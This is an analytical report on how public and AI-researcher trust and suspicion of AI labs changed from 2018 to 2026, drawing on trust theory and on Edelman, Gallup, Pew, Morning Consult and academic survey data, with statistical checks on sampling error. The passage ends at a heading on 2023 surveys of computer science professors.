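# Public and professional suspicion of AI labs, and how it has changed since 2018

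## What it means to trust or suspect an AI lab

AI labs are the companies and institutes that build the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Suspicion of a lab is doubt about its motives or honesty, which both the public and AI researchers express. It is different from fear of the technology, since a person can think AI is dangerous no matter who controls it, or think it is harmless and still believe very little of what its makers say. Pollsters have asked about both since at least 2018, but their questions often blur the two, so interpreting the results requires knowing what it means to trust an AI lab.

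Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and it has since moved its work into a for-profit company. In 2018 OpenAI published its first GPT model and Google published BERT, and within about a year language researchers were routinely building on models like these. The much larger GPT-3 followed in 2020. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. In 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups into Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had left OpenAI years before, started xAI. By 2026 the labs had become consumer brands, and the polling firm Morning Consult tracks dozens of AI names every day in more than 40 countries (*AI Trust Report 2026*, 2026). As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading labs.

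### Foundation models and the companies that make them

These models are commonly called foundation models, a name researchers have disputed. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred Stanford University researchers. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The training is mostly self-supervised, meaning that the exercises come from the raw data without human labelling. BERT, for instance, learned by guessing words that its trainers had blanked out of sentences. A developer can then adapt the model to a narrower job by training it further on examples or by describing the job in a written prompt. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known foundation models, but models of images, speech or proteins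 count too.

Many products are built on a few models, and Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that each product inherits the defects of the model it is adapted from. This matters for trust because the customers of a bank or a hospital may depend on a lab they have never heard of.

The Stanford group chose the name "foundation model" after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, including "platform model" and "polymodel", according to *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a reply to critics published by the university's institute for human-centred AI. They wanted a word for something unfinished that other things are built on. They found "large language model" too narrow and avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supply first principles. They admitted from the start that they could not "characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy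 or not".

Several researchers disliked the name "foundation models" anyway. The Berkeley computer scientist Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, objected on scientific grounds that language models had no contact with the physical world through senses or movement. He called them "castles in the air" that were useful but no basis for AI research as a whole. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, objected that a foundation ought to be reliable and that these models failed erratically. They described the models as lousy at arithmetic and without a natural way to use databases, but neither is true of current systems.

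The complaints about motive and power have lasted better. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom Marcus and Davis quote, called the name "foundation models" a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposed that any future AI must include such models. The linguist Emily Bender feared that exaggerated claims would crowd out other research. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the name "an attempt at erasure". She said anyone who searched for it would miss the existing criticism of large language models, including the story of Timnit Gebru. Google fired Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on those models. Percy Liang, the director of the Stanford centre, answered that a foundation can be a bad one, and that these models were shaky foundations.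 Stanford HAI later granted that the name might lessen or even erase the older criticism, but argued that it also gave the criticism more weight because so much now depended on the models.

In this report, an AI lab is an organisation that trains foundation models. A firm that only builds an app on somebody else's model does not count. The labs that matter most for public trust are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The cost of training has kept the number of labs small from early on. Tech Brew put the reported cost of training GPT-3 at $12 million and noted that such sums largely confine ownership of these models to the biggest technology companies.

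### Trust and trustworthiness

A widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. On this definition, trust is a state of mind, separate from any risky act it leads to, and it requires having something to lose. Someone who could monitor everything a lab did and punish misconduct would have little need to trust it, but hardly anyone outside a lab can do this.

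Mayer and colleagues argued that people decide whether to trust another party by judging its competence (which they call ability), goodwill (benevolence) and integrity. Competence is skill in a particular domain, so a person may trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important client. Goodwill means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable, so a company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle. Mayer and colleagues treat the three as separable, and a shortage of any one can undermine trust. People also bring a general readiness to trust, or a lack of it, to every new case.

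The model has to be adapted to fit a lab. Mayer and colleagues built it for two parties inside an organisation, such as a mentor and a protégé, where goodwill means a specific attachment. OpenAI has no attachment to any particular user, so a lab's goodwill has to mean a more general concern for the people its AI models affect. Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have little direct evidence of goodwill and rely on hearsay and on whether words match deeds. Most of the public never gets beyond that stage with a lab. If the model applies to labs, a broken promise should be unusually damaging to trust in them.

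The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether trust requires goodwill. Annette Baier argues that we feel betrayed when a friend breaks faith, and not merely disappointed as we would be by a broken alarm clock, because we count on the friend's goodwill. For Katherine Hawley, to trust people is to believe that they have a commitment and will act in line with it, whatever their motive. Hawley's account suits companies fairly well, since a person could trust a lab to keep a published safety promise because breaking it would be ruinous, without thinking the lab is kind.

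A lab is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (June 2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill used this distinction to argue that more trust is a stupid aim. Many people trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. A sensible person wants to trust those who are trustworthy and not those who aren't, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand; O'Neill does not include goodwill. By this standard, a fall in trust in AI labs is not a loss in itself. The public may be mistaken, or may have started to judge the labs more accurately.

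O'Neill also thought that people who want to be trusted cannot rebuild trust themselves, because other people give it. They can only supply evidence that they are trustworthy, and good evidence comes from making themselves vulnerable in turn to the people whose trust they want. Her example is a shop that lets her return socks with no questions asked.

### Distrust, suspicion, no opinion and worry about AI

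*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies on attitudes to AI, found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers focused on it.

Distrust of a lab is a settled expectation that it will act badly or fail. It is more than an absence of trust, since a person can neither trust nor distrust a lab, and more than a decision not to rely on it, which may have an innocent reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from relying on people because one sees them as malevolent, incompetent or lacking in integrity. These are the opposites of the qualities in the three-part model, so one can distrust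 people for being careless without thinking them wicked.

Suspicion is doubt about a lab's motives or honesty that leads people to discount what it says, short of settled distrust. Mayer and colleagues cite the Yale studies of persuasion, published by Hovland, Janis and Kelley in 1953, which tied a speaker's credibility to expertise and to whether the speaker had a motive to lie. By this account, experts lose credibility when they have something to gain, even though they are still experts. The quarrel among professionals over the term "foundation model" was a small example. Riedl took the name for promotion and discounted it for that reason, without calling the Stanford group incompetent. Listeners have a stronger reason to discount what a lab says about a model it is selling.

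Many people have no opinion of AI labs, and a single percentage can hide them. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", and offers "don't know / no opinion" as a separate answer. If a survey leaves out that option, or a headline gives only the share who trust Anthropic, people who have never thought about the company look like its critics. People also claim knowledge they lack, so when *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) asked respondents whether they had heard of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, it included decoys such as "Talos Systems" to check the answers.

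People who worry about AI as a technology also tend to distrust the companies that make it, but the link is loose. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from online panels, which the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, ran in May–July 2023. Perceived risk from AI and trust in AI companies had a correlation of −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Squaring that figure shows that differences in one account for about 15% of the differences in the other.

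People can feel warmly about AI while distrusting the companies that develop it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected metaphors for AI from over 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and found that people generally saw it as warm and competent, with warmth rising over the period. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey found that only 23% of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits. Gallup asks about trust in businesses that use AI, so a reply may concern a bank or a retailer more than a lab.

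### Three cases

User numbers are poor evidence of trust in a lab, because people often use products from companies they distrust. Mayer and colleagues list several reasons why people cooperate without trust, including a lack of alternatives and stakes too low to matter. A woman who distrusts OpenAI may still use ChatGPT every day for recipes and work emails, but check anything important and keep her medical history to herself. People usually take such precautions with those they distrust but have to deal with. She may also think OpenAI is very good at building models, since competence is only one of the three judgements. Using AI while distrusting it seems fairly common among young people, at least when the distrust is of the technology rather than the labs. Gallup reported in 2026 that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, and that their generation had grown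 more negative about AI despite taking it up.

A researcher may think a lab is sincere but unable to control its models. This researcher distrusts the lab within a limited domain but does not suspect it, because they believe what it says, including what it says about danger. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a well-meaning mentor who does not know whom in the company to tell what, and who could do real harm to a protégé's career. Competence is specific to a task, so the same lab can excel at making models powerful and fall short at keeping them under control. Only better control, or a decision not to build, would reassure this researcher. More openness might worry them further if it revealed how weak the controls were.

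The last case is a voter who distrusts the labs and trusts Congress even less. If a pollster asks him only which of the two should handle AI, he picks the labs, and the pollster could report his answer as confidence in them even though he only distrusts them less. Average responses to the Sentience Institute's survey show a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 7, Bullock and colleagues report average trust of 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments, both below the midpoint of 4. The survey asked about governments in general, not Congress in particular. People who trusted the companies also tended to trust governments, with a correlation of 0.68. Perhaps this reflects the general readiness to trust that Mayer and colleagues describe, or perhaps some people give higher marks to everything.

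Respondents wanted AI regulated even though they had little trust in government. Their support for government regulation that slows AI development averaged 4.90 out of 7.

### What survey questions about AI companies measure

O'Neill saw little value in polls on trust because they don't capture the distinctions people make in ordinary life. If you ask people whether they trust fishmongers, she said, the sensible reply is "To do what?" Her objection is a good one against general questions about trust, but weaker against questions that name the task. The Sentience Institute's survey included both kinds.

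For the general item, Pauketat and colleagues told respondents that AI systems have many parts and asked how much they trusted each one. The list included "companies", engineers, training data, the algorithm, the output and governments. They also asked whether people trust that "the creators of large language models", with OpenAI and GPT-4 as examples, "put safety over profits", and whether people trust that the creators of an AI "can control all current and future versions" of it.

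| Item | Answers | Result, 2023 | What a low answer may express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in "companies" | Slider from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much) | Mean 3.42 | Any kind of distrust, or a vague dislike |
| Safety over profits | No, not sure, yes | 23% yes | Doubt about goodwill or integrity |
| Control of current and future versions | No, not sure, yes | 27% yes | Doubt about competence, or worry about AI itself |

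O'Neill's complaint fits the general item, which leaves respondents to decide which companies they have in mind and what they are trusting them to do. The safety-over-profits question comes closest to measuring suspicion, because it is about motive. The control question requires so much that even someone who admires a lab could answer no, believing that nobody can promise to control every future version of anything. Its 27% result is therefore weak evidence of ill feeling towards the companies.

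"Not sure" deserves attention as well. To compute averages, Bullock and colleagues scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. The safety-over-profits item has a mean of 3.19 on that scoring, and with 23% answering yes, this implies that about half said no and more than a quarter were not sure. It would be wrong, then, to read the 23% as meaning that the other 77% distrust the labs. (The published mean for the control item, 4.84, looks like a misprint. It repeats the figure for a question about governments, and the combined average implies about 3.4.)

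Bullock and colleagues then averaged the three items into a single index of trust in the industry. The answers are fairly consistent, which gives some support for combining them. Their reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) is 0.76, where 1 is perfect consistency, which suggests that ordinary respondents separate motive from ability less sharply than the theory does. But the average hides the people who do separate them. A researcher who thinks a lab is sincere but unable to control its models would score 7 on safety over profits and 1 on control, for an average of 4. Someone who had never thought about the labs and answered "not sure" to both would get the same average.

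## How public trust in AI companies has moved since 2018

No single poll series covers American trust in AI companies for the whole period since 2018, so any account of it has to combine several polls. Each pollster names a different kind of company, asks about a different task and offers different answer choices. The results are more consistent on the direction of trust than on its level. Trust fell between 2019 and 2024 in the one series that covers those years. It then rose until some point in 2025 and slipped back, and by the spring of 2026 it was no lower than in 2024.

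### Tech companies in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report the earliest useful survey. They polled 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov on 6–14 June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release. Asked about confidence in various organisations to develop AI, 44% had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" in tech companies, compared with 50% for university researchers and 49% for the US military. When asked about managing the development and use of AI in the public's best interests, 41% had confidence in tech companies and 26% in the federal government.

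Each respondent rated only five of 15 organisations, so about 670 people rated tech companies, and the 44% has a margin of error of about four points. The bigger problem with using it as a baseline is that it measures confidence in big technology firms that happened to be working on AI. Zhang and Dafoe named Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as tech companies. They gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit, which it still was, with a short description for people who had never heard of it.

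Respondents had less confidence in Facebook than in any other organisation in the survey, and more than four in ten had none at all. Each of the named tech giants scored lower on managing AI than "tech companies" in general. The survey came two months after Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a leak of Facebook users' data, but the scandal can't fully explain the results. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that Facebook had already done substantially worse than other organisations in a July 2017 pilot. It also cites Pew Research Center polling which found that Americans' feelings about tech companies had become much more negative since 2015.

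### Edelman's figures, 2019 to 2024

Only the public relations firm Edelman has US figures covering the years before ChatGPT. Each year it asks people how much they trust businesses in various parts of the technology industry "to do what is right", on a nine-point scale, and counts the top four points as trust. Edelman's *Insights for the Tech Sector* (2024) shows American trust in AI companies falling from 50% in 2019 to 35% in 2024. The readings in between ranged from 41% to 45%. Much of the decline therefore came before ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and at least six points came between the last two readings.

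Edelman's fifteen-point fall is the steepest in any of the US series, but it is based on few people because Edelman asks only a fifth of its sample this question. If it interviewed 1,000 Americans a year, 200 would be asked, and the margin of error on a change between two years would be nearly ten points. The fifteen-point fall is larger than that, but changes from one year to the next mean very little.

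The party breakdown in Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) also calls for caution. It puts trust at 38% among Democrats, 25% among independents and 24% among Republicans, but these figures can average to the overall 35% only if nearly four-fifths of Americans are Democrats. Either the party figures and the total come from different groups of respondents, or one of the numbers is wrong.

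Edelman also found that trust in the technology industry as a whole fell from around 70% to about 60% in the US and Britain over the same five years. On these figures, AI companies lost perhaps five points more than the industry as a whole. Edelman's more recent findings are on related subjects. *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reported that 32% of Americans were comfortable with businesses using AI, and *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported a three-point worldwide fall in trust in technology companies of all kinds.

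### Businesses that use AI: Gallup, 2023 to 2026

Each spring since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The respondents belong to Gallup's panel, which is a probability sample. Gallup chooses people at random by telephone number or postal address, and nobody can sign up on their own. The table shows the answers alongside those to a question about AI itself from the same survey.

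| Dates | Adults surveyed | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" on AI | Think AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | 21% | 40% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 23% | 31% |
| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% | 31% |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | 27% | 39% |

When Gallup first asked in May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, about four in five Americans had little or no trust in businesses on AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley, told Tech Brew (2023) that he was surprised such distrust extended so far beyond the usual tech critics. If the general public ever trusted companies with AI, either that trust had ended by then or Gallup's question did not capture it.

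Trust then rose, mostly between 2024 and 2025, and Bentley-Gallup (2025) found the increase in every major demographic group. The share who did not trust businesses at all fell from 38% in 2023 to 33% and then 28%. Gallup (2025) found that only 3% trusted businesses "a lot". The improvement came largely from people moving from "not at all" towards the middle answers.

Trust on AI rose eight points between 2024 and 2025, while the share of Americans who thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives rose only from 63% to 65%. A better opinion of business in general therefore does not explain the rise. In 2026, according to Gallup (2026), both measures fell by four points, with the positive-effect figure dropping from 65% to 61%, so some of the lost trust may have had nothing to do with AI.

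#### Is a four-point fall larger than sampling error?

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes trust as "down slightly", from 31% to 27%. Two random samples will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, so the fall needs comparing with the difference that chance alone could produce. For two independent simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents:

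√(0.31 × 0.69 / 3,007 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 3,270) ≈ 0.0115

That is 1.15 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 2.2 points. A four-point fall clears it comfortably.

The formula is too generous to Gallup, however, because it treats every answer as equally important. Gallup gives extra weight to people from groups that its sample under-represents, and uneven weights make the results noisier. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. Gallup's published margin for 2025, which allows for it, is ±2.8 points for shares near 50%. A simple random sample of 3,007 people would have a margin of ±1.79. The design effect is the square of the ratio:

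(2.8 / 1.79)² ≈ 2.45

The 3,007 interviews give about as much information as a simple random sample of 1,200. If the design effect was the same in 2026, the margin of error on the change grows from 2.2 points to 3.5, a factor of √2.45, or about 1.57.

The four-point fall is still only just larger than the margin of error, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 7.5 points. The figures are also rounded, so 31% and 27% could be 30.5% and 27.4%, a fall of about three points, which would be within the margin. Some panel members may have answered in both years, which would narrow the margin somewhat. The eight-point rise in 2025 is much more certain because its margin, calculated the same way, is about three points.

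Trust in businesses on AI fell much further among adults under 30, from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. They had been about as trusting as everyone else in 2025, but by 2026 they were the least trusting age group, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). The margin of error is larger for a smaller group. It would be about 7.5 points on the change if a fifth of each sample was under 30, and more than ten if only a tenth was. On its own, the ten-point fall could be partly chance, especially as Gallup singled out the group with the biggest drop. But the same age group also turned against AI on the harm question, from 36% to 47%, so a real shift seems likely.

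### Pew and Morning Consult

Pew Research Center has asked Americans twice how much confidence they have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% answered "not too much" or "none". The second survey, *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), used another probability sample, of 5,119 adults. The other answers hardly changed: "a great deal" or "quite a bit" stayed at 8% combined, "some" went from 24% to 25%, and "not sure" went from 8% to 6%.

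On a matching question about government, the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between the same two surveys. The question about companies was therefore probably sensitive enough to detect a change, but opinion of them stayed the same on balance.

Morning Consult's question about brands measures something closer to reputation. Net trust is the share of respondents who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages net trust over ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Meta AI and xAI. The average rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

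Average net trust across the ten brands can rise simply because more people have heard of them. In March and April 2026, 25% of Americans trusted the typical brand "a lot" or "some", 17% distrusted it, and 58% had no opinion. For Anthropic and xAI, about three-quarters or more had no opinion. If 20% of people trust a company and 12% distrust it, its net trust is 8. If both shares double as the company becomes better known, net trust rises to 16, although people with an opinion are no more favourable than before. The average also counts all ten brands equally, so Character.AI affects it as much as OpenAI does. Several of the brands, such as Microsoft Copilot and Apple Intelligence, also benefit from the reputation of a much older company.

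Pew's flat line may be consistent with the other two series. Gallup's figures rose between May 2024 and May 2025 and were lower by May 2026, and Morning Consult's peaked in October 2025. Pew's polls in August 2024 and February 2026 could have missed the whole rise and fall. The overall changes are fairly similar: Gallup's 2026 figure is four points above its 2024 figure, Morning Consult's April 2026 figure is two points above its first, and Pew's is unchanged.

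### Why the levels differ so much

The latest figures for the share of Americans who trust companies on AI run from 8% to 35%, depending on who asks and how.

| Poll | Whom people are trusting, and with what | Answers that count as trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Tech companies, to develop AI | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" | 44% |
| Edelman, 2024 | AI companies, to do what is right | Top four points of nine | 35% |
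| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | AI companies, to decide how AI is developed and used | Trust | 15% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | "A great deal" or "quite a bit" | 8% |
| Laughlin, March–April 2026 | Average AI brand, to do the right thing | "A lot" or "some" | 25% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | "A lot" or "some" | 27% |

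Much of the spread between polls comes from how they treat half-hearted answers. Gallup counts "some" as trust, while on Pew's scale "some" is the middle answer, with two warmer ones above it. Adding Pew's "some" to the 8% makes 33%, not far from Gallup's 27%. Gallup's trusting and distrusting answers also add up to 100%, while more than half of Morning Consult's respondents choose "no opinion".

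The 17-point difference between the 44% from 2018 and the 27% from 2026 does not measure a fall in trust, because the company, the task, the answer options and the sampling method all changed. Trust may well have fallen over those eight years, given Edelman's figures for 2019 to 2024, but this table does not show by how much.

The lowest result for AI companies specifically comes from a survey commissioned by one of them, Anthropic (2026). YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%) and independent experts (43%). Anthropic had no obvious motive to make its own industry look bad, so its sponsorship gives little reason to discount the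 result. The large sample does not rule out bias, because YouGov recruited from its online panel and the ±0.6-point margin of error does not account for differences between people who join such panels and people who don't.

Polls disagree about whether the public now trusts AI companies less than the federal government. In 2018 people trusted tech companies much more than the government, but in Anthropic's poll AI companies rank below it. Pew's respondents in 2026 had less confidence in the government than in companies. In a separate Morning Consult poll of 1,048 adults in May 2026, those who thought the federal government could not be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who thought it could by 28 points, compared with 14 points for AI companies. The most likely explanation is that the polls asked about different tasks. Anthropic asked who should be trusted to make decisions about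 AI, which is a question about authority. A person can expect companies to handle AI more competently than Congress would and still object to their deciding its future.

The same Morning Consult report gives net trust of −14 for "AI companies" and an average of +8.5 for AI brands. Both can be right, because the first figure concerns the responsible use of AI and the second concerns a brand's general conduct. A lab's press office could cite the second figure, and its critics could cite the first.

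### Worry about AI is a different series

Journalists often illustrate distrust of AI companies with another Pew question, which Pew has asked for longer and which shows a larger change. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. In June 2026, 52% were, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

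Part of the change could be due to wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) notes that in 2021 Pew began with a short definition and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn to do things like recognise speech or pictures. Later versions just say "artificial intelligence (AI)". Speech recognition is a fairly harmless example, and dropping it leaves people free to think of whatever alarms them most. Pew treats the results as one trend, and a fifteen-point rise is probably too large for wording alone to explain, but nobody has measured how much of it the wording explains.

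Even if all of the rise is real, it doesn't by itself show that trust in companies fell, because the question wasn't about companies. People may be more worried because AI has become more capable, or because they expect to lose their jobs to it, without thinking any worse of the firms. The answers to Pew's question about companies support this distinction, since they did not change between 2024 and 2026.

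Gallup's table is stronger evidence because the same people answered both questions. Between 2023 and 2024, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell nine points, while trust in businesses rose only two, which is within sampling error. The next year, the share who saw more harm than good did not change, but trust rose eight points. In 2026, the share who saw more harm rose almost to its 2023 level, while trust fell by less than half of what it had gained. If both questions measured the same feeling, the answers should have moved together.

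Zhang and Dafoe found something similar among individuals in 2018. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, they found that respondents who trusted corporations to develop AI were no more likely than others to support developing it. This surprised them, because studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trust the institutions behind a technology tend to accept it. They had not planned the analysis in advance and described it as exploratory. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, by contrast, found a moderate link between distrust of AI companies and perceived risk from AI. Perhaps the link strengthened after ChatGPT gave people a clearer idea of who makes AI, but the two surveys asked such different questions that the contrast may mean nothing. Bullock and colleagues presented the 2023 figures as a baseline, so those figures cannot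 show whether trust has changed since.

More Americans view AI itself negatively than positively. Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026, all of them probability samples, and found this in every one. He left out opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the question to a random sample, the figure was 3%.

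The shares of positive and negative answers varied a great deal with the options offered. In Gallup's survey, 52% said AI did equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University in March 2026, which offered no middle answer, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. Most of the difference in positive answers probably comes from people who would have chosen a middle answer. The same thing must happen in polls about companies, which is a good reason to follow one question over time instead of comparing different questions in the same month.

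### More people use chatbots, and trust has stayed low

In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults who use AI chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The true increase may be larger. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) notes that Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever do. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would count as a user in the first survey but not the second. Morning Consult found similar growth, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. About a quarter of adults now use a chatbot every day.

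Over the same eighteen months, confidence in the companies did not change. Some of the new users must distrust the companies whose products they use. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in US companies on AI, the two groups must overlap by at least eight percentage points (49 + 59 − 100), or about one user in six. The real overlap is almost certainly much larger, since the minimum would require every non-user to lack confidence.

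Anthropic found that the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and in private trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than other people did. They wanted government involvement in AI about as much as everyone else (74% against 71%). It is hard to tell whether using AI made them more trusting or whether more trusting people took it up first. These heavy users were younger, better educated and more often male than the public, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology.

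Using chatbots could build some trust in AI companies without changing the national figures much. If starting to use a chatbot made a person 20 percentage points more likely to have at least some confidence in AI companies, a 16-point rise in the share of people using chatbots would raise the national figure by only about three points (0.16 × 20). Pew's figure rose from 32% to 33%. Sampling error could explain most of the two-point gap, and bad news about the companies could have offset the rest. The data are harder to reconcile with a very large effect, or with the hope that people will come to trust AI companies simply by getting used to their products.

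People also use chatbots for serious matters. One adult in five told Pew that they use them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump or a drug dose is relying on the product, perhaps after checking its answer elsewhere, and a bad answer could harm them. But they don't necessarily trust the company. They may never have thought about it, or they may have thought about it and used the chatbot anyway because a doctor's appointment was too expensive.

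## How far AI researchers have trusted the labs

AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge the labs, because they read the labs' papers, build on their models and often know people who work there. Most Americans, by contrast, have no opinion of Anthropic. But researchers also have a stake in the labs, which may employ them or compete with their universities for staff. Pollsters have surveyed researchers much less often than the public, and apparently never twice with the same question about named labs. In the existing surveys, researchers had only limited trust in the companies in 2019, and by 2024 American experts had about as little confidence in them as the public did, despite being far more enthusiastic about AI itself.

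### Trust in named companies in 2019

The only known survey of AI researchers' trust in particular labs comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", on a scale of 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal).

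The question is about a specific company and a specific task, so O'Neill's objection to general trust polls barely applies here. In the question, the company also has real power over the outcome, which makes people vulnerable to it, as the definition of trust requires.

Each respondent rated five organisations picked at random, so every average for researchers in the table comes from only about 100 to 130 people. The last column gives scores from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of the American public, which used a similar scale but asked about confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI.

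| Organisation | AI researchers, 2019 | Standard error | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | 0.06 | 1.35 |
| European Union | 1.98 | 0.06 | – |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | 0.08 | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | 0.09 | – |
| Google | 1.35 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| Apple | 1.05 | 0.07 | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
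| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.78 |

OpenAI scored highest among the companies, but its 1.50 is only halfway between "not too much" trust and "a fair amount". Even the top of its 95% interval, about 1.66, falls short of "a fair amount". OpenAI had announced six months before the survey that it would stop being a pure non-profit, so researchers who followed the news were already rating a partly commercial company. Researchers trusted the European Union and scientific associations a good deal more. Zhang and colleagues note that the neutral scientific bodies at the top of the ranking play a fairly small part in developing AI. These bodies are probably easier to trust because they have never had to choose between profit and the public interest.

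OpenAI's lead over the next three companies could easily be an accident of sampling. Its lead over Google is 0.15. The standard error of that lead combines those of the two scores:

√(0.08² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.106

That makes the margin of error about 0.21, so the true difference could be anywhere from 0.36 in OpenAI's favour to 0.06 in Google's. If researchers trusted the two companies equally, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one survey in six. A few people rated both companies, but too few to change the result much. The differences between OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepMind are even smaller. The survey therefore shows that researchers trusted these four companies more than Apple, Amazon and Facebook, but it can't be used to rank the four.

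Researchers also distinguished more sharply between companies than the public did. Across the five companies both groups rated, researchers' scores spanned 0.85 points and the public's spanned 0.48. Researchers gave Google and Microsoft higher scores than the public had, and Amazon and Facebook lower ones. Facebook came last of the American companies in both surveys. It ran one of the most respected AI research groups at the time, so researchers presumably doubted its goodwill or integrity rather than its competence.

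The paper's chart shows trust in "tech companies" at 0.98 among researchers and 1.33 among the public, but the two figures were measured differently. The researchers' figure is an average over ten companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba, which all scored below 0.7. Without these three Chinese firms, it rises to about 1.18. The public rated the phrase "tech companies" rather than a list of firms.

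Compared with people who ignored the invitation, the respondents had published less influential work and were more likely to work in universities (80% against 68%). Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying sign of bias overall, but they thought the two conferences might under-represent industry researchers who work on products. They replaced "I don't know" answers with an average, so the scores don't show how many researchers had no view of a lab.

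### Computer science professors in 2023

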